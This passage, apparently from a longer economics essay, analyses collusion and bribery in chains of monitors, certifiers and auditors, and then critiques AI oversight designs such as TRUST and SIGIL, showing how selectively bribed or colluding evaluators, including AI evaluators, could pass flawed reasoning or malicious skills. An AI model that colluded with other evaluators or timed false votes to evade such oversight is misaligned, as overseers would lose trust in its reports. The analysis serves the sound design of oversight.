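In his model, the first monitor can investigate a possible crime at a cost, do nothing, or make an accusation without evidence. If it accuses someone, a second monitor has the same choices in checking whether the accusation was well founded. The chain continues until a monitor reports that it found nothing. A monitor that exposes the previous one receives a reward, and the previous one pays a fine.

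Suppose a monitor finds proof that its predecessor made a false accusation. The reward for saying so is 40, and the predecessor's fine would be 50. Any payment between 40 and 50 for keeping quiet leaves both of them better off, so the discovery stays hidden. To prevent this, the reward must be at least as large as the fine. It must also cover the risk that the next monitor wrongly accuses this one. In general, monitor n will reveal what it found only if

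Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αPₙ,

where Rₙ is its reward, Pₙ₋₁ is the fine its predecessor would pay, Pₙ is the fine it would pay itself, and α is the chance of a wrongful accusation.

But a reward of 50 also tempts the monitor to accuse its predecessor without investigating. Suppose the next monitor always investigates honestly and detects 80% of false accusations. The fine for a false accusation must then be at least 50/0.8 = 62.5. To stop the next monitor from taking a bribe to hide a false accusation, the company must pay it at least 62.5, which raises the next fine to about 78. The rewards grow by a quarter at each level, so they exceed 460 after ten levels and 4,300 after twenty.

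Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor investigates truthfully in any equilibrium where the rewards are high enough to prevent bought silence. The monitor whose reward reaches the limit has no reason to be honest. The monitor before it then faces no real check and has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first monitor. If the rewards are too low to prevent bought silence, monitors hide every true discovery, so any accusation they make is false. Dismissal cannot replace the growing fines, because a position in the company's example is never worth more than 100.

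The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested arranging monitors in a loop, in which B monitors A, C monitors how B does this, and A monitors C. Strulovici objects that each monitor then has indirect control over its own monitor, which makes collusion easier.

His theorem assumes that neighbouring monitors can make any deal that benefits both. He acknowledges that placing two or more monitors at each level might make this harder. The basic model also assumes that a monitor who reports nothing faces no further investigation. When he drops this assumption, punishments still grow without limit if the chance of detecting a false accusation and the chance of detecting a hidden discovery add up to less than 1.

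### When the evidence runs out

A sequence of checkers can fail even without bribery. In his 2020 paper, Strulovici leaves out payments between investigators and asks whether incentives could lead people who don't care about the truth to report it. His main example is a drug test in sport, in which one laboratory tests an athlete's first blood sample and a second laboratory later tests the only other sample.

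Nobody can contradict the second laboratory, because no blood is left. If it benefits from a positive or a negative result, it can report that result without risk. If it has no preference, it has no reason to pay for the test. Either way, its report does not depend on what is in the sample. The first laboratory knows this, so it has nothing to gain from an accurate report either.

The same argument applies to a thousand samples, or to any number with a known upper limit. Strulovici points out the paradox that the evidence never runs out, because investigators who expect it to run out never use it. People can also make evidence scarce on purpose. Strulovici gives the example of the historian Fritz Tobias, who argued that one man had set fire to the German parliament in 1933 and, until his death, hid an affidavit that contradicted this.

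The problem does not arise when anyone can check the evidence repeatedly, as they can with a mathematical proof. Strulovici shows that a designer can then get arbitrarily close to the truth by paying selfish investigators according to whether later findings support their reports, provided the rewards and punishments are large enough. The company should therefore keep an unaltered copy of every batch. But if investigators could pay each other, it would still face the problem of the monitoring chain.

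Strulovici concludes that learning through intermediaries fails completely when four conditions all hold: the intermediaries do not care about the truth, the evidence can run out, nothing ever reveals the truth publicly, and the intermediaries report one after another. Removing any one of these conditions may be enough to allow some learning. For instance, if the two laboratories report at the same time, an authority can reward them for agreeing. But the laboratories can agree on a result in advance, and the authority may itself prefer a particular result.

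Even a small chance of meeting an honest investigator can help. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a later checker cares about the truth and will expose a false report by A, while the other checkers ignore A's conduct. To deter a bribe of 10, the total loss on exposure must then exceed 200, including the 95 from lost reputation. The investigators must also believe that this chance exists. If everyone thinks an honest checker is corrupt, they ignore its findings, and the company cannot use those findings to reward or punish anyone else. A society without any ethical agents may be able to settle mathematical questions, but Strulovici's result gives reason to doubt it could reliably investigate crimes or enforce its own rules.

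### Spreading a few trusted checks

Most overseers can trust at least one checker, even if only themselves, but that checker's time is limited. In the essay-grading example, a teaching assistant's occasional checks were enough to make careful grading the best choice. But when a trusted checker examines evaluators directly, its workload grows in proportion to their number.

De Alfaro and colleagues arrange the evaluators in a tree with a trusted supervisor at the top. Suppose each evaluator on the lowest level completes ten tasks. Each evaluator on a higher level, like the supervisor, repeats one task from each of the ten evaluators directly below. Anyone whose answer differs from their superior's is penalized, and nobody knows which task their superior will repeat.

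The penalty must be large enough to make careful work worthwhile even though superiors also make mistakes. If each evaluator does k tasks and the target error rate is ε, the penalty must be at least

km/(1−2ε),

where m is the rate at which the effort per task rises as the evaluator lowers its error rate near ε. With k = 10, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 20/0.8 = 25. The factor 1−2ε is there because a superior's mistakes sometimes penalise correct answers and so weaken the reward for accuracy. With the same penalty but no tree, the supervisor would have to check just over 80% of the evaluators directly.

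| Tasks | Trusted checks without a tree | Trusted checks with a tree | Evaluators in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 80 | 10 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 10 | 1,110 |
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 11,110 |

In the largest tree, this comes to fewer than one trusted check per thousand evaluators. The company also has one task per evaluator repeated, which adds about 11% to the total work.

In de Alfaro and colleagues' model, the tree has no corrupt equilibrium, unlike peer prediction. The supervisor is honest, so the ten evaluators directly below do best to be accurate. Those below them face accurate superiors, and so on down the tree. This requires evaluators to know which level they are on. Otherwise, all 1,110 evaluators in the middle row could agree to give the same answer to every task. Each would have less than a 1% chance of facing the supervisor, and anyone who answered honestly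 would probably disagree with a superior following the agreement.

This proof covers the temptation to save effort, but it leaves out bribes. If the supplier pays 10 to an evaluator on the lowest level for one false answer, the penalty must exceed 100 instead of 25, because the superior repeats only one of that evaluator's ten tasks. If the superior gets that task, the evaluator would pay almost 100 for a matching false answer. The superior's own superior also repeats only one task in ten, so the superior will refuse the bribe only if its penalty exceeds 1,000. By the same reasoning, the penalty on the top level must exceed 10,000.

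These penalties grow like the rewards in Strulovici's chain, but they stop growing at the supervisor, who can't be bribed. The company would need the same penalty of 10,000 if the supervisor checked ten of the 10,000 tasks at random. The tree therefore makes trusted checks no more powerful at the top level when evaluators can find and pay each other. Its advantage depends on keeping superiors and subordinates from identifying each other. The company can try to do this because de Alfaro and colleagues' scheme requires it to tell evaluators only their level.

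## Why evaluators must earn a rent, and what the record of human auditors shows

Even a perfect check deters only an evaluator that has something to lose. Without a deposit, evaluator A can lose only its reputation rent, which so far has been an assumed 5 a week in the running example.

Solving the deterrence inequality for r gives the smallest rent that keeps A honest:

r > (g−c)(1−δ)/(pδ).

In the example this minimum is 10 × 0.05/0.19, or about 2.6 a week, so the company pays almost twice what an ordinary bribe requires. At δ = 0.9 the minimum rises to about 5.6. If δ stays at 0.95 but detection falls to 1%, the minimum rises to about 53.

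### Who pays the rent

In Becker and Stigler's model of public enforcers, the employer pays the rent as part of the wage. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) summarise Becker and Stigler's argument as saying that higher wages reduce corruption if someone supervises the agents. As evidence for that condition, they cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in the purchasing departments of Buenos Aires hospitals only when an audit was reasonably likely.

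In a market, customers have to pay the rent through the price. Suppose A sells reports to clients who cannot judge a report until they have relied on it. A careful report costs A 4 to produce and a careless one costs nothing. If competition pushes the price down to 4, an honest evaluator earns nothing above its costs, so A has no future profit to lose if a client finds out it was careless, and carelessness saves it 4. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the price must exceed about 5.05 to keep A careful. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) cites Klein and Leffler (1981) for the general point that a reputation requires prices above marginal cost.

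A rival could offer the same report for 4.50. Clients who understood the incentives would turn it down, because an evaluator charging that price would have too little to lose. Strausz models what happens when clients reason this way and sellers can bribe the certifier.

### A certifier who can take bribes

In each round of the model, a new producer arrives with one good to sell. Its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the producer knows it. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be, so without a certifier every good sells for ½.

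Now suppose an honest certifier charges a fee f to measure and announce a product's quality. Producers whose quality is above 2f pay the fee, and the others sell uncertified. Uncertified goods then range in quality from 0 to 2f and sell for their average, f, so a producer with quality 2f gets f either way. The share of producers who buy a certificate is 1−2f. If inspection costs nothing, the certifier earns f(1−2f) a round on average. This is highest at the monopoly fee of 0.25, where it equals 0.125.

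With bribery, a round has four steps:

1. The producer arrives and learns its quality.
2. Before inspecting anything, the certifier may offer to sell a certificate of quality 1 for a bribe b.
3. A producer that accepts gets the certificate without an inspection. One that refuses can insist on an honest inspection for f or sell uncertified. The certifier cannot falsify a result without the producer's help.
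4. Buyers bid for the good and learn its true quality after using it. If the certificate was false, they never trust the certifier again, and its profits end.

A bribe of b is worth λb to the certifier, where λ is at most 1. Strausz illustrates a low λ with Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and allegedly received lucrative additional contracts instead of cash.

The most tempting bribe is just under 1−f. A producer with a quality below 2f would otherwise sell for f, so a top certificate is worth 1−f to it. Better producers refuse to pay that much and buy an honest inspection. The certifier therefore compares a gain of λ(1−f) now with all its later profits, and it stays honest if

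δf(1−2f)/(1−δ) ≥ λ(1−f).

This is the deterrence inequality again, with certain detection, a rent of f(1−2f) and a collusion gain of λ(1−f). The fee now affects both the rent and the gain. The table sets λ to 1.

| Fee | Share of producers who buy a certificate | Profit per round | Largest bribe | Lowest δ that keeps the certifier honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.90 | 0.918 |
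| 0.20 | 60% | 0.120 | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| 0.25 (monopoly fee) | 50% | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 0.293 | 41% | 0.121 | 0.71 | 0.854 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.080 | 0.60 | 0.882 |

Fees of 0.10 and 0.40 bring in the same profit, but the certifier needs less patience to stay honest at the higher fee. When the fee rises, more producers stay uncertified and the price of uncertified goods goes up, so a bad producer gains less from a false certificate and will pay a smaller bribe for it. Raising the fee slightly above the monopoly level lowers the bribe enough to outweigh the tiny fall in profit. Strausz concludes that honest certification sometimes requires a price above the monopoly price.

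But the effect is small in this example. Honesty requires a fee above 0.25 only for discount factors between 0.854 and 0.857. The form of the bribe matters much more. If λ is ½, the threshold at the monopoly fee falls from 0.857 to 0.75.

### Why certification tends towards a single certifier

Suppose two certifiers each charge 0.25 and share the producers equally. Each earns half as much as a sole certifier would, but a bribe is still worth 0.75 to the one that receives it. If δ is the chance of surviving another round, each needs 12 expected future rounds to stay honest, while a sole certifier needs six. The minimum δ for honesty therefore rises from 0.857 to 0.923, and changing the fee can't bring it below about 0.921.

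At δ = 0.9, a sole certifier would therefore be honest at any fee from about 0.13 to 0.42, while two certifiers with equal shares would not be honest at any fee. Strausz shows that price competition leaves only one in business. Rivals undercut one another until the fee reaches 0.13. A lower fee wins no customers because buyers would not trust the certificates, and at 0.13 the market provides just enough profit to keep one certifier honest. This assumes that buyers can work out which fees are credible and that they trust the cheapest certifier whose fee is credible.

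The argument also depends on each producer needing only one certifier, whereas the company in the running example requires two signatures. If the company split a single rent of 5 between A and B, each would accept a bribe above 9.5. But the supplier would have to bribe both, for a total of 19, the same amount it would take to bribe one evaluator who earned the full rent.

The advantage of concentration helps explain why producers use an outside certifier. Suppose ten long-lived producers take turns selling, and each tries to build its own reputation by announcing its quality truthfully. Each sells only once in ten rounds, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.960. A certifier that serves all ten stays honest with δ as low as 0.854, because it can take a bribe from only one producer at a time but would lose its future business with all of them.

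Strausz applies this reasoning to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting. Consulting contracts can serve as bribes, but they can also be part of the income that a dishonest auditor stands to lose. He warns that the separation may therefore make auditors easier to corrupt, though he does not estimate which effect is larger.

In the equilibria Strausz studies, the certifier never lies. Stolper (2011), in *The Credibility of Certifiers*, describes a certifier that sells false certificates even though buyers expect it to. Suppose 100 sellers have good products, each worth 1 more to buyers than a bad one, and every false certificate costs the certifier 0.8 in expected penalties. If buyers believed all certificates, sellers of bad products would pay 1 for a certificate, so the certifier would sell some. Buyers anticipate this and pay less for certified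 goods. The certifier stops at 25 false certificates, because only 100 of the 125 certified products are then good and a certificate is worth only 0.8.

The certifier then collects 100 in fees, the same as it would earn if it were honest and buyers believed it, but it pays 20 in penalties. Raising the penalty to 0.9 would cut the number of false certificates to about 11 and raise the certifier's profit from 80 to 90, so the certifier would welcome tougher enforcement. Stolper shows that the certifier would oppose tougher enforcement under other assumptions, for example if the expected penalty grew exponentially with the number of false certificates.

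### Revealing less to make bribes smaller

A certifier can also protect its honesty by publishing less than it knows. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner (2013) extend Strausz's approach to producers who choose how much to invest in quality. In one of their examples, quality is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the two higher levels are equally likely. At the certifier's best fee of 3/8, producers invest enough to have a 3/8 chance of making a product worth certifying, so the certifier earns 9/64 a round.

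If certificates show the exact quality, a producer with a worthless product would pay a bribe of up to 1 for the best certificate. If they show only that the quality is above zero, every certified product sells for 0.75, so the largest bribe falls to 0.75. The certifier's ordinary profit stays the same, so the lowest discount factor that keeps it honest falls from 64/73 (about 0.877) to 16/19 (about 0.842). Pollrich and Wagner print these thresholds as 16/19 and 16/20, which do not match the profit their assumptions imply, but the threshold falls either way.

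Their main model has only two quality levels, 0 and 1, so the certifier has to add noise. Suppose a producer pays x²/2 for a probability x of making a good product. With full disclosure, the best fee is 0.5, half the products are good, and the certifier earns 0.25 a round. It could sell a false certificate for up to 1, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.8.

Now suppose the certifier gives a good product the top certificate only two-thirds of the time and gives all other products a second certificate. Products with the second certificate sell for 0.25, because a quarter of them are good. All producers are willing to pay a fee of 0.25, and the certifier's profit is still 0.25 a round. A bad producer would again pay up to 1 for the top certificate, but the certifier now gives up that producer's ordinary fee, so its net gain is only 0.75. The threshold falls to 0.75.

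The noise is useful only at discount factors between 0.75 and 0.8. A more patient certifier can disclose everything, and a less patient one would take the bribe even with noisy certificates. If bad products sometimes received the top certificate by chance, a bad product with that certificate would no longer prove bribery, and buyers would have to punish honest certifiers too. Pollrich and Wagner prove that a rule with this kind of noise cannot keep a certifier honest at any discount factor where full disclosure fails.

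### When accuracy drives customers away

In these models, a reputation for honest reports is good for business. When sellers choose the certifier, that may be true only up to a point. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, study a certifier that charges sellers a fixed fee before the inspection, whether or not their products pass. Good products always pass, and bad ones pass with a probability that depends on the certifier's accuracy.

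Suppose the fee is 0.2 and there are 40 sellers with good products, worth 1 to buyers, and 60 with bad products, worth nothing. Sellers with good products could keep them instead, and the value they place on doing so is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bouvard and Levy's formulas then give the following results.

| Chance that a bad product passes | Price of a certified product | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | Total applicants |
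| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.4 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 2/7 | 0.7 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2/9 | 0.9 | 28 | 14 | 42 |

Greater accuracy raises the price of certified products, which attracts good sellers. At first it also attracts bad sellers, because those who pass by mistake get the higher price too. Once accuracy rises beyond some point, bad sellers expect to fail and leave faster than good ones arrive. The certifier's income depends on the total number of sellers, so it earns less at the highest accuracy in the table than at the middle one.

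A certifier with a strong reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to do worse work so that bad sellers will come back, even though no one offers it a bribe and it earns nothing extra for a pass. Bouvard and Levy hold the fee fixed, but they argue that the effect would persist under any pricing that lets the certifier profit from bad sellers without losing too many good ones.

Competition between two certifiers can make them more accurate or more lenient. If each seller can use only one, good sellers go to the more accurate certifier and bad sellers follow, so each certifier has more reason to be accurate. If sellers can collect certificates from both, the certifiers share the same customers, and each has more reason to be lenient.

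### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

An overseer can remove the reward for leniency by choosing and paying the evaluators itself. Duflo and colleagues tested this, together with other changes, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit yearly audits from firms that the plants chose and paid. Under the formal rules, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

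Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years. The 240 plants in the control group kept the existing system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

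Late in the second year, the colleges made unannounced checks at some control plants, so the researchers could compare reports with independent readings in both groups. Auditors in the control group falsely reported compliance in 29% of cases, often with readings just below the legal limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to do so. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at treatment plants than at control plants, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms joining the scheme. Average pollution at treatment plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

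The experiment changed several quantities in the deterrence inequality at once. Auditors could no longer win future business by being lenient, which lowered the collusion gain g. The repeated readings raised the detection probability p, though not necessarily to 0.2, because pollution varies and one mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied. Accuracy pay added an immediate cost to false reports.

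The rent may hardly have risen. The average fee went up by about 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper readings cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who had previously taken none would have earned about 5,000 less per audit by doing honest work under the new system, although costs varied and some would have earned more. The two-year limit also gave auditors less reason to protect their place in the scheme. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the combination of independent assignment, checks and accuracy pay than for the reputation rent.

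All treatment plants received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, checks alone would provide weak incentives, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work.

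### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

The closest field evidence on the rent comes from credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The companies that issue the debt pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business, but a third agency, Fitch, then grew through mergers and expansion. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

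Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, use the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of the study period (1995 to 2006), Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in one part of the transport industry. They examine how the two older agencies' ratings changed with Fitch's share, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

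As Fitch's share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one comparison, companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

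Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future rents that had made accuracy worthwhile. On this reading, r fell while issuers went on paying the agencies and evidence of mistakes remained slow to arrive, because agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before the debt falls due.

However, the study does not measure r. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, although Becker and Milbourn attribute much of the industry's growth to complex financial products outside their study. They argue that competition still lowers the rent in a market of a given size. They also cannot fully separate a loss of reputation incentives from the other effects of Fitch's arrival, because Fitch's market share was not randomly assigned.

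Becker and Milbourn test several other explanations for their results. Accounting data predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that Fitch did not simply expand where defaults were harder to predict. Issuers also had little opportunity to shop around for favourable ratings, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. The results also held when Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual share with a prediction based only on its position in 1995.

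Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examine the effect of Fitch's market share in the same corporate bond market. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. These changes do not by themselves show whether ratings became more accurate, and a general fall in rents would not explain why the two competitors had opposite effects.

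Competition has also improved evaluations in other markets, according to two studies cited by Becker and Milbourn. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008) found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) found that competition had positive effects among analysts who forecast company results. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and mistakes come to light much sooner than with bond ratings because the forecasts are short-term. One theoretical reason competition might help is that the threat of losing customers is credible only if they can go elsewhere.

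Who pays can also determine whether future business encourages accuracy or leniency. Duflo and colleagues describe how Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

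## What recent proofs for AI and decentralised evaluation assume

In Gujarat and in the market for credit ratings, the evaluators' incentives depended on who paid them and who checked their reports. Several recent designs for overseeing AI systems use software for both jobs. It holds deposits, compares votes and adjusts reputation scores by fixed rules, and the designs come with guarantees against dishonest participants. Whether such a guarantee covers collusion depends on what a participant can gain in the model, who decides that a report was wrong, and whether anyone has calculated the future loss. It also depends on whether the result is a proof of dominance, an equilibrium or a simulation.

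### Committees that audit an AI model's reasoning

*TRUST* splits a model's written reasoning into segments and sends each one to a committee of auditors, who may be ordinary programs, language models or human experts. Auditors submit sealed votes and open them only after voting closes, which prevents them from copying each other but not from agreeing on their votes beforehand. A segment passes if auditors holding at least 66% of the committee's deposits vote for it.

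Each human auditor has a reputation between 0 and 1, which is a moving average of how often their votes agree with the consensus. The latest vote has a weight of one tenth. Reputation affects only the chance that an auditor who votes against the consensus loses part of their deposit. In the worked example, where the reward is 6 and the penalty is 8, this chance falls from 50% at a reputation of 0 to 20% at a reputation of 1.

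Reputation adds little to the deterrent. An honest auditor who errs 30% of the time expects to earn 3.72 per segment with a perfect reputation and 3.00 with none. Because the score is a moving average, one bad vote can never reduce later pay by more than this difference of 0.72, however patient the auditor is.

The same auditor's reputation averages 0.7 in the long run. At that level, a deliberate false vote lowers its expected pay for the segment from about 3.5 to −2.3 and its later pay by about 0.5. A bribe of 6.5 would therefore be enough to buy the vote, even if every other auditor were honest. The payoffs in *TRUST* do not include bribes or other outside gains.

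The main theorem has three parts. Over a chosen period, the probability that the system rejects any valid piece of reasoning stays below a target. An honest auditor almost certainly makes a profit, and a malicious one almost certainly makes a loss. For the honest auditor to profit, the rules must satisfy

reward > (error rate/(1 − error rate)) × penalty × highest chance of a penalty.

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 1.71, well below the reward of 6. A second condition requires the lowest chance of a penalty to be at least one third. The 2025 version of *TRUST* used 20%. The 2026 version acknowledges that this is too low and raises it to 35%.

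The conclusion about malicious auditors holds without the higher figure, because the proof assumes that they always vote wrongly. Such an auditor never earns the reward and loses at least 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 per segment, which is the minimum loss that the theorem states for this example.

But a corrupt auditor has no reason to vote wrongly every time. One that sells one vote in ten and is otherwise honest would earn about 2.9 per segment before bribes, compared with 3.5 for always voting honestly. The theorem shows that indiscriminate sabotage loses money, but not whether a well-chosen false vote also does. The 2026 version states that its model does not include adversaries who time their attacks, and relies on random assignment, sealed votes and the reputation score to discourage them.

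Both versions claim that the system remains correct with up to 30% malicious participants. In the 2026 version, this figure applies to human auditors, who handle only 5% to 10% of segments. The analysis assumes that programs never make mistakes, and that language models make mistakes but are never malicious. An overseer who used this analysis to address collusion between AI evaluators would therefore be assuming that such collusion doesn't happen.

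The 2026 version also gives a formula for the chance that a committee passes a valid segment. It reports a chance of about 85% for five human auditors when four votes are needed, honest auditors err 30% of the time and 10% of auditors are malicious. With these values, the formula gives 39%. The table applies the formula to other shares of malicious auditors, and to flawed segments, where a wrong vote is a vote to pass.

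| Malicious human auditors | Valid segment passes | Flawed segment passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 3% |
| 10% | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 18% | 20% |

At 30%, each vote is right only 49% of the time, so the committee passes flawed segments slightly more often than valid ones. The theorem can still hold for the reasoning as a whole, because it adds up the results from all segments, and programs and language models check most of those. But its safety guarantee concerns valid reasoning that fails the audit, while colluders would usually want flawed reasoning to pass.

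### Auditors who vet skills

Shen and colleagues' proof for SIGIL, their system for vetting skills, assumes that when one auditor decides how to vote, the other 19 vote truthfully. Under this assumption, a malicious skill always fails, and its developer loses the publication fee and any bribe. The only equilibrium is therefore for the developer to submit a harmless skill and the auditor to vote truthfully.

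The proof leaves out the developer's gain from getting a malicious skill approved, because a single bribed vote cannot achieve that. In practice, the developer can bribe several auditors, and if approval is valuable enough, the bribes may not stay below the penalty, as the proof assumes they do.

An honest majority among all auditors does not guarantee one on every committee. SIGIL can approve a skill after only five auditors have reviewed it, if at least 60% of the votes, weighted by reputation, are in favour. If the five have equal reputations, three colluders are enough. If SIGIL drew these committees at random from 20 auditors, six colluders would control about 13% of them, and eight would control about 30%. But SIGIL's auditors choose which skills to review, so colluders could all claim the same one.

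Shen and colleagues report much lower risks in a test of new identities. When 40% of the auditors are malicious and newcomers start with a tenth of the maximum reputation, committees approve 0.84% of malicious skills. If newcomers start with four-tenths of the maximum, committees approve 7.9%. A low starting reputation protects the system against someone who registers many accounts at once, but much less against auditors who build good reputations before they collude.

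The low starting weight also burdens honest newcomers, much like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. SIGIL pays auditors in proportion to their reputation, so a newcomer earns about 0.056 for voting with the majority but loses 1.12 for voting against it. A newcomer therefore loses money unless it agrees with the majority more than 95% of the time. The most accurate single auditing method that Shen and colleagues tested was right 96.0% of the time.

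Their simulation follows 20 auditors, five of them malicious, for 600 rounds. Five auditors vote in each round. Each auditor starts with 100 credits and gains 0.56 or loses 1.12 per vote, the payoffs used earlier. Reputation starts at 100 out of 1,000, rises by 15 or falls by 30 after each vote, and shrinks slightly over time.

| Auditor's behaviour | Final credits | Final reputation |
| --- | --- | --- |
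| Always honest | 189.25 | 744.84 |
| Honest 80% of the time | 147.66 | 327.24 |
| Votes falsely half the time | 34.59 | 11.69 |
| Votes correctly only 30% of the time | 0 | 5.96 |

The proof covers a single vote by an auditor who makes no mistakes. The simulation adds repeated votes and honest errors, and shows that an auditor who is wrong a fifth of the time can stay in business. But the financial ranking follows almost directly from the payment rule. When the penalty is twice the reward, an auditor makes money only by being right more than two-thirds of the time.

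Shen and colleagues conclude that honest auditing is the dominant long-run strategy, but they compare only four fixed patterns of behaviour, which cannot establish this. None of the four is an auditor that sells only a few votes. Under the simulation's rules, an auditor that never erred by accident but voted falsely for a bribe in one case out of ten would vote about 150 times and finish with roughly 159 credits and a reputation of about 500, plus some 15 bribes. Even without the bribes, it would have more credits and a higher reputation than the honest auditor who errs one time in five.

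The simulation also leaves out the financial value of reputation, because it pays every auditor as if its score were perfect. We can estimate that value from SIGIL's actual pay rule. If a re-audit exposes a false vote, the auditor's reputation is 45 points lower than after a correct vote, which reduces its pay by about 0.025 credits for each later vote. Since the gap shrinks by 0.5% a round and the auditor votes in one round out of four, the total loss is at most about 1.3 credits. By comparison, an auditor with a perfect reputation immediately loses 1.68 credits by voting against an honest majority. Reputation could therefore substantially strengthen the deterrent for a patient auditor, but only if someone exposes the false vote.

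### Reputation in place of a deposit

Shi and colleagues propose AME, a framework that shares the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who contributed data, models and prompts. Providers of computing power do the training and image generation, and can save money by doing less work than they were paid for. Each provider puts down a deposit, and random audits check some of its tasks. Unlike *TRUST* and SIGIL, AME includes the discounted value of future earnings in its condition for honesty.

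Let R be the payment for a task, g the cost a provider saves by cheating, and p the chance of an audit. A provider that fails an audit loses the payment, a fraction k of its deposit S, and future earnings worth L today. Honesty is the better choice if

p(R + kS + L) > g.

Solving for the deposit gives

S > (g/p − R − L)/k.

This is the earlier condition F + L > g/p, where the fine F is the lost payment plus the lost part of the deposit. Shi and colleagues assume that cheating harms a provider's reputation only if an audit finds it, which makes the required deposit larger and the result more conservative.

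Suppose a task pays 20, cheating saves the provider 10, and the audit probability is 0.2. To deter cheating, a failed audit must cost the provider more than 50. The provider forfeits the payment of 20, so the lost deposit and future earnings must total more than 30.

| Future earnings lost, L | Deposit needed if an audit can take all of it | Deposit needed if an audit can take half |
| --- | --- | --- |
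| 0 | Above 30 | Above 60 |
| 10 | Above 20 | Above 40 |
| 20 | Above 10 | Above 20 |
| More than 30 | None | None |

Shi and colleagues state that a provider has no reason to cheat, even with a low deposit, once the lost future earnings, L, are at least as large as the cost saved, which is 10 in this example. But with L = 10 and no deposit, the expected loss from cheating is only 0.2 × (20 + 10) = 6, so the provider still gains 4 by cheating. Their bound requires L to exceed 30. The simpler condition mistakenly leaves out the audit probability, so at this payment and saving it is sufficient only if the company audits more than a third of tasks.

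Whether L can reach 30 depends on how earnings respond to reputation. Shi and colleagues use a moving-average score and assume that a better score brings higher earnings, but don't specify by how much. Suppose earnings are proportional to the score and a perfect score earns 20 per task. If each result has a weight of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95, a failed audit costs the provider about 13.1 in future earnings, so it must still put down a deposit above 16.9 to bring the total loss above 30. Even an extremely patient provider would lose no more than 20 in future earnings, so it would need a deposit above 10.

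More frequent audits can remove the need for a deposit. With L at 13.1 and a forfeited payment of 20, a provider with no deposit has no reason to cheat if the audit probability is above 0.302. At an audit probability of 0.2, a deposit would also be unnecessary if cheating saved less than 6.6.

This result compares constant honesty with one act of cheating while the deposit is intact. If failed audits take only part of the deposit and the provider does not have to replenish it, the shrinking-deposit problem that Shang and colleagues identified returns. The bound also covers only one provider facing an audit it cannot corrupt. To apply it to collusion between evaluators, an overseer would have to include bribes in g and set p to the probability of detecting collusion.

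### Penalties in networks of agents

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) considers networks of up to several hundred agents that share resources or work on common tasks. No agent sees the whole network. A tamper-proof log records the agents' actions, and statistical tests look for changes that might indicate collusion or hoarding. When a test detects a violation, an algorithm estimates which agents caused it. The system can then change those agents' rewards, modify their behaviour directly or restrict their communications.

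Designers define the violations in advance, so colluders cannot make their conduct acceptable by outvoting the others. However, the designers must express each violation as a rule that the system can check. With such rules, the system can detect an unfair division of resources more easily than a false report about the quality of a batch of software.

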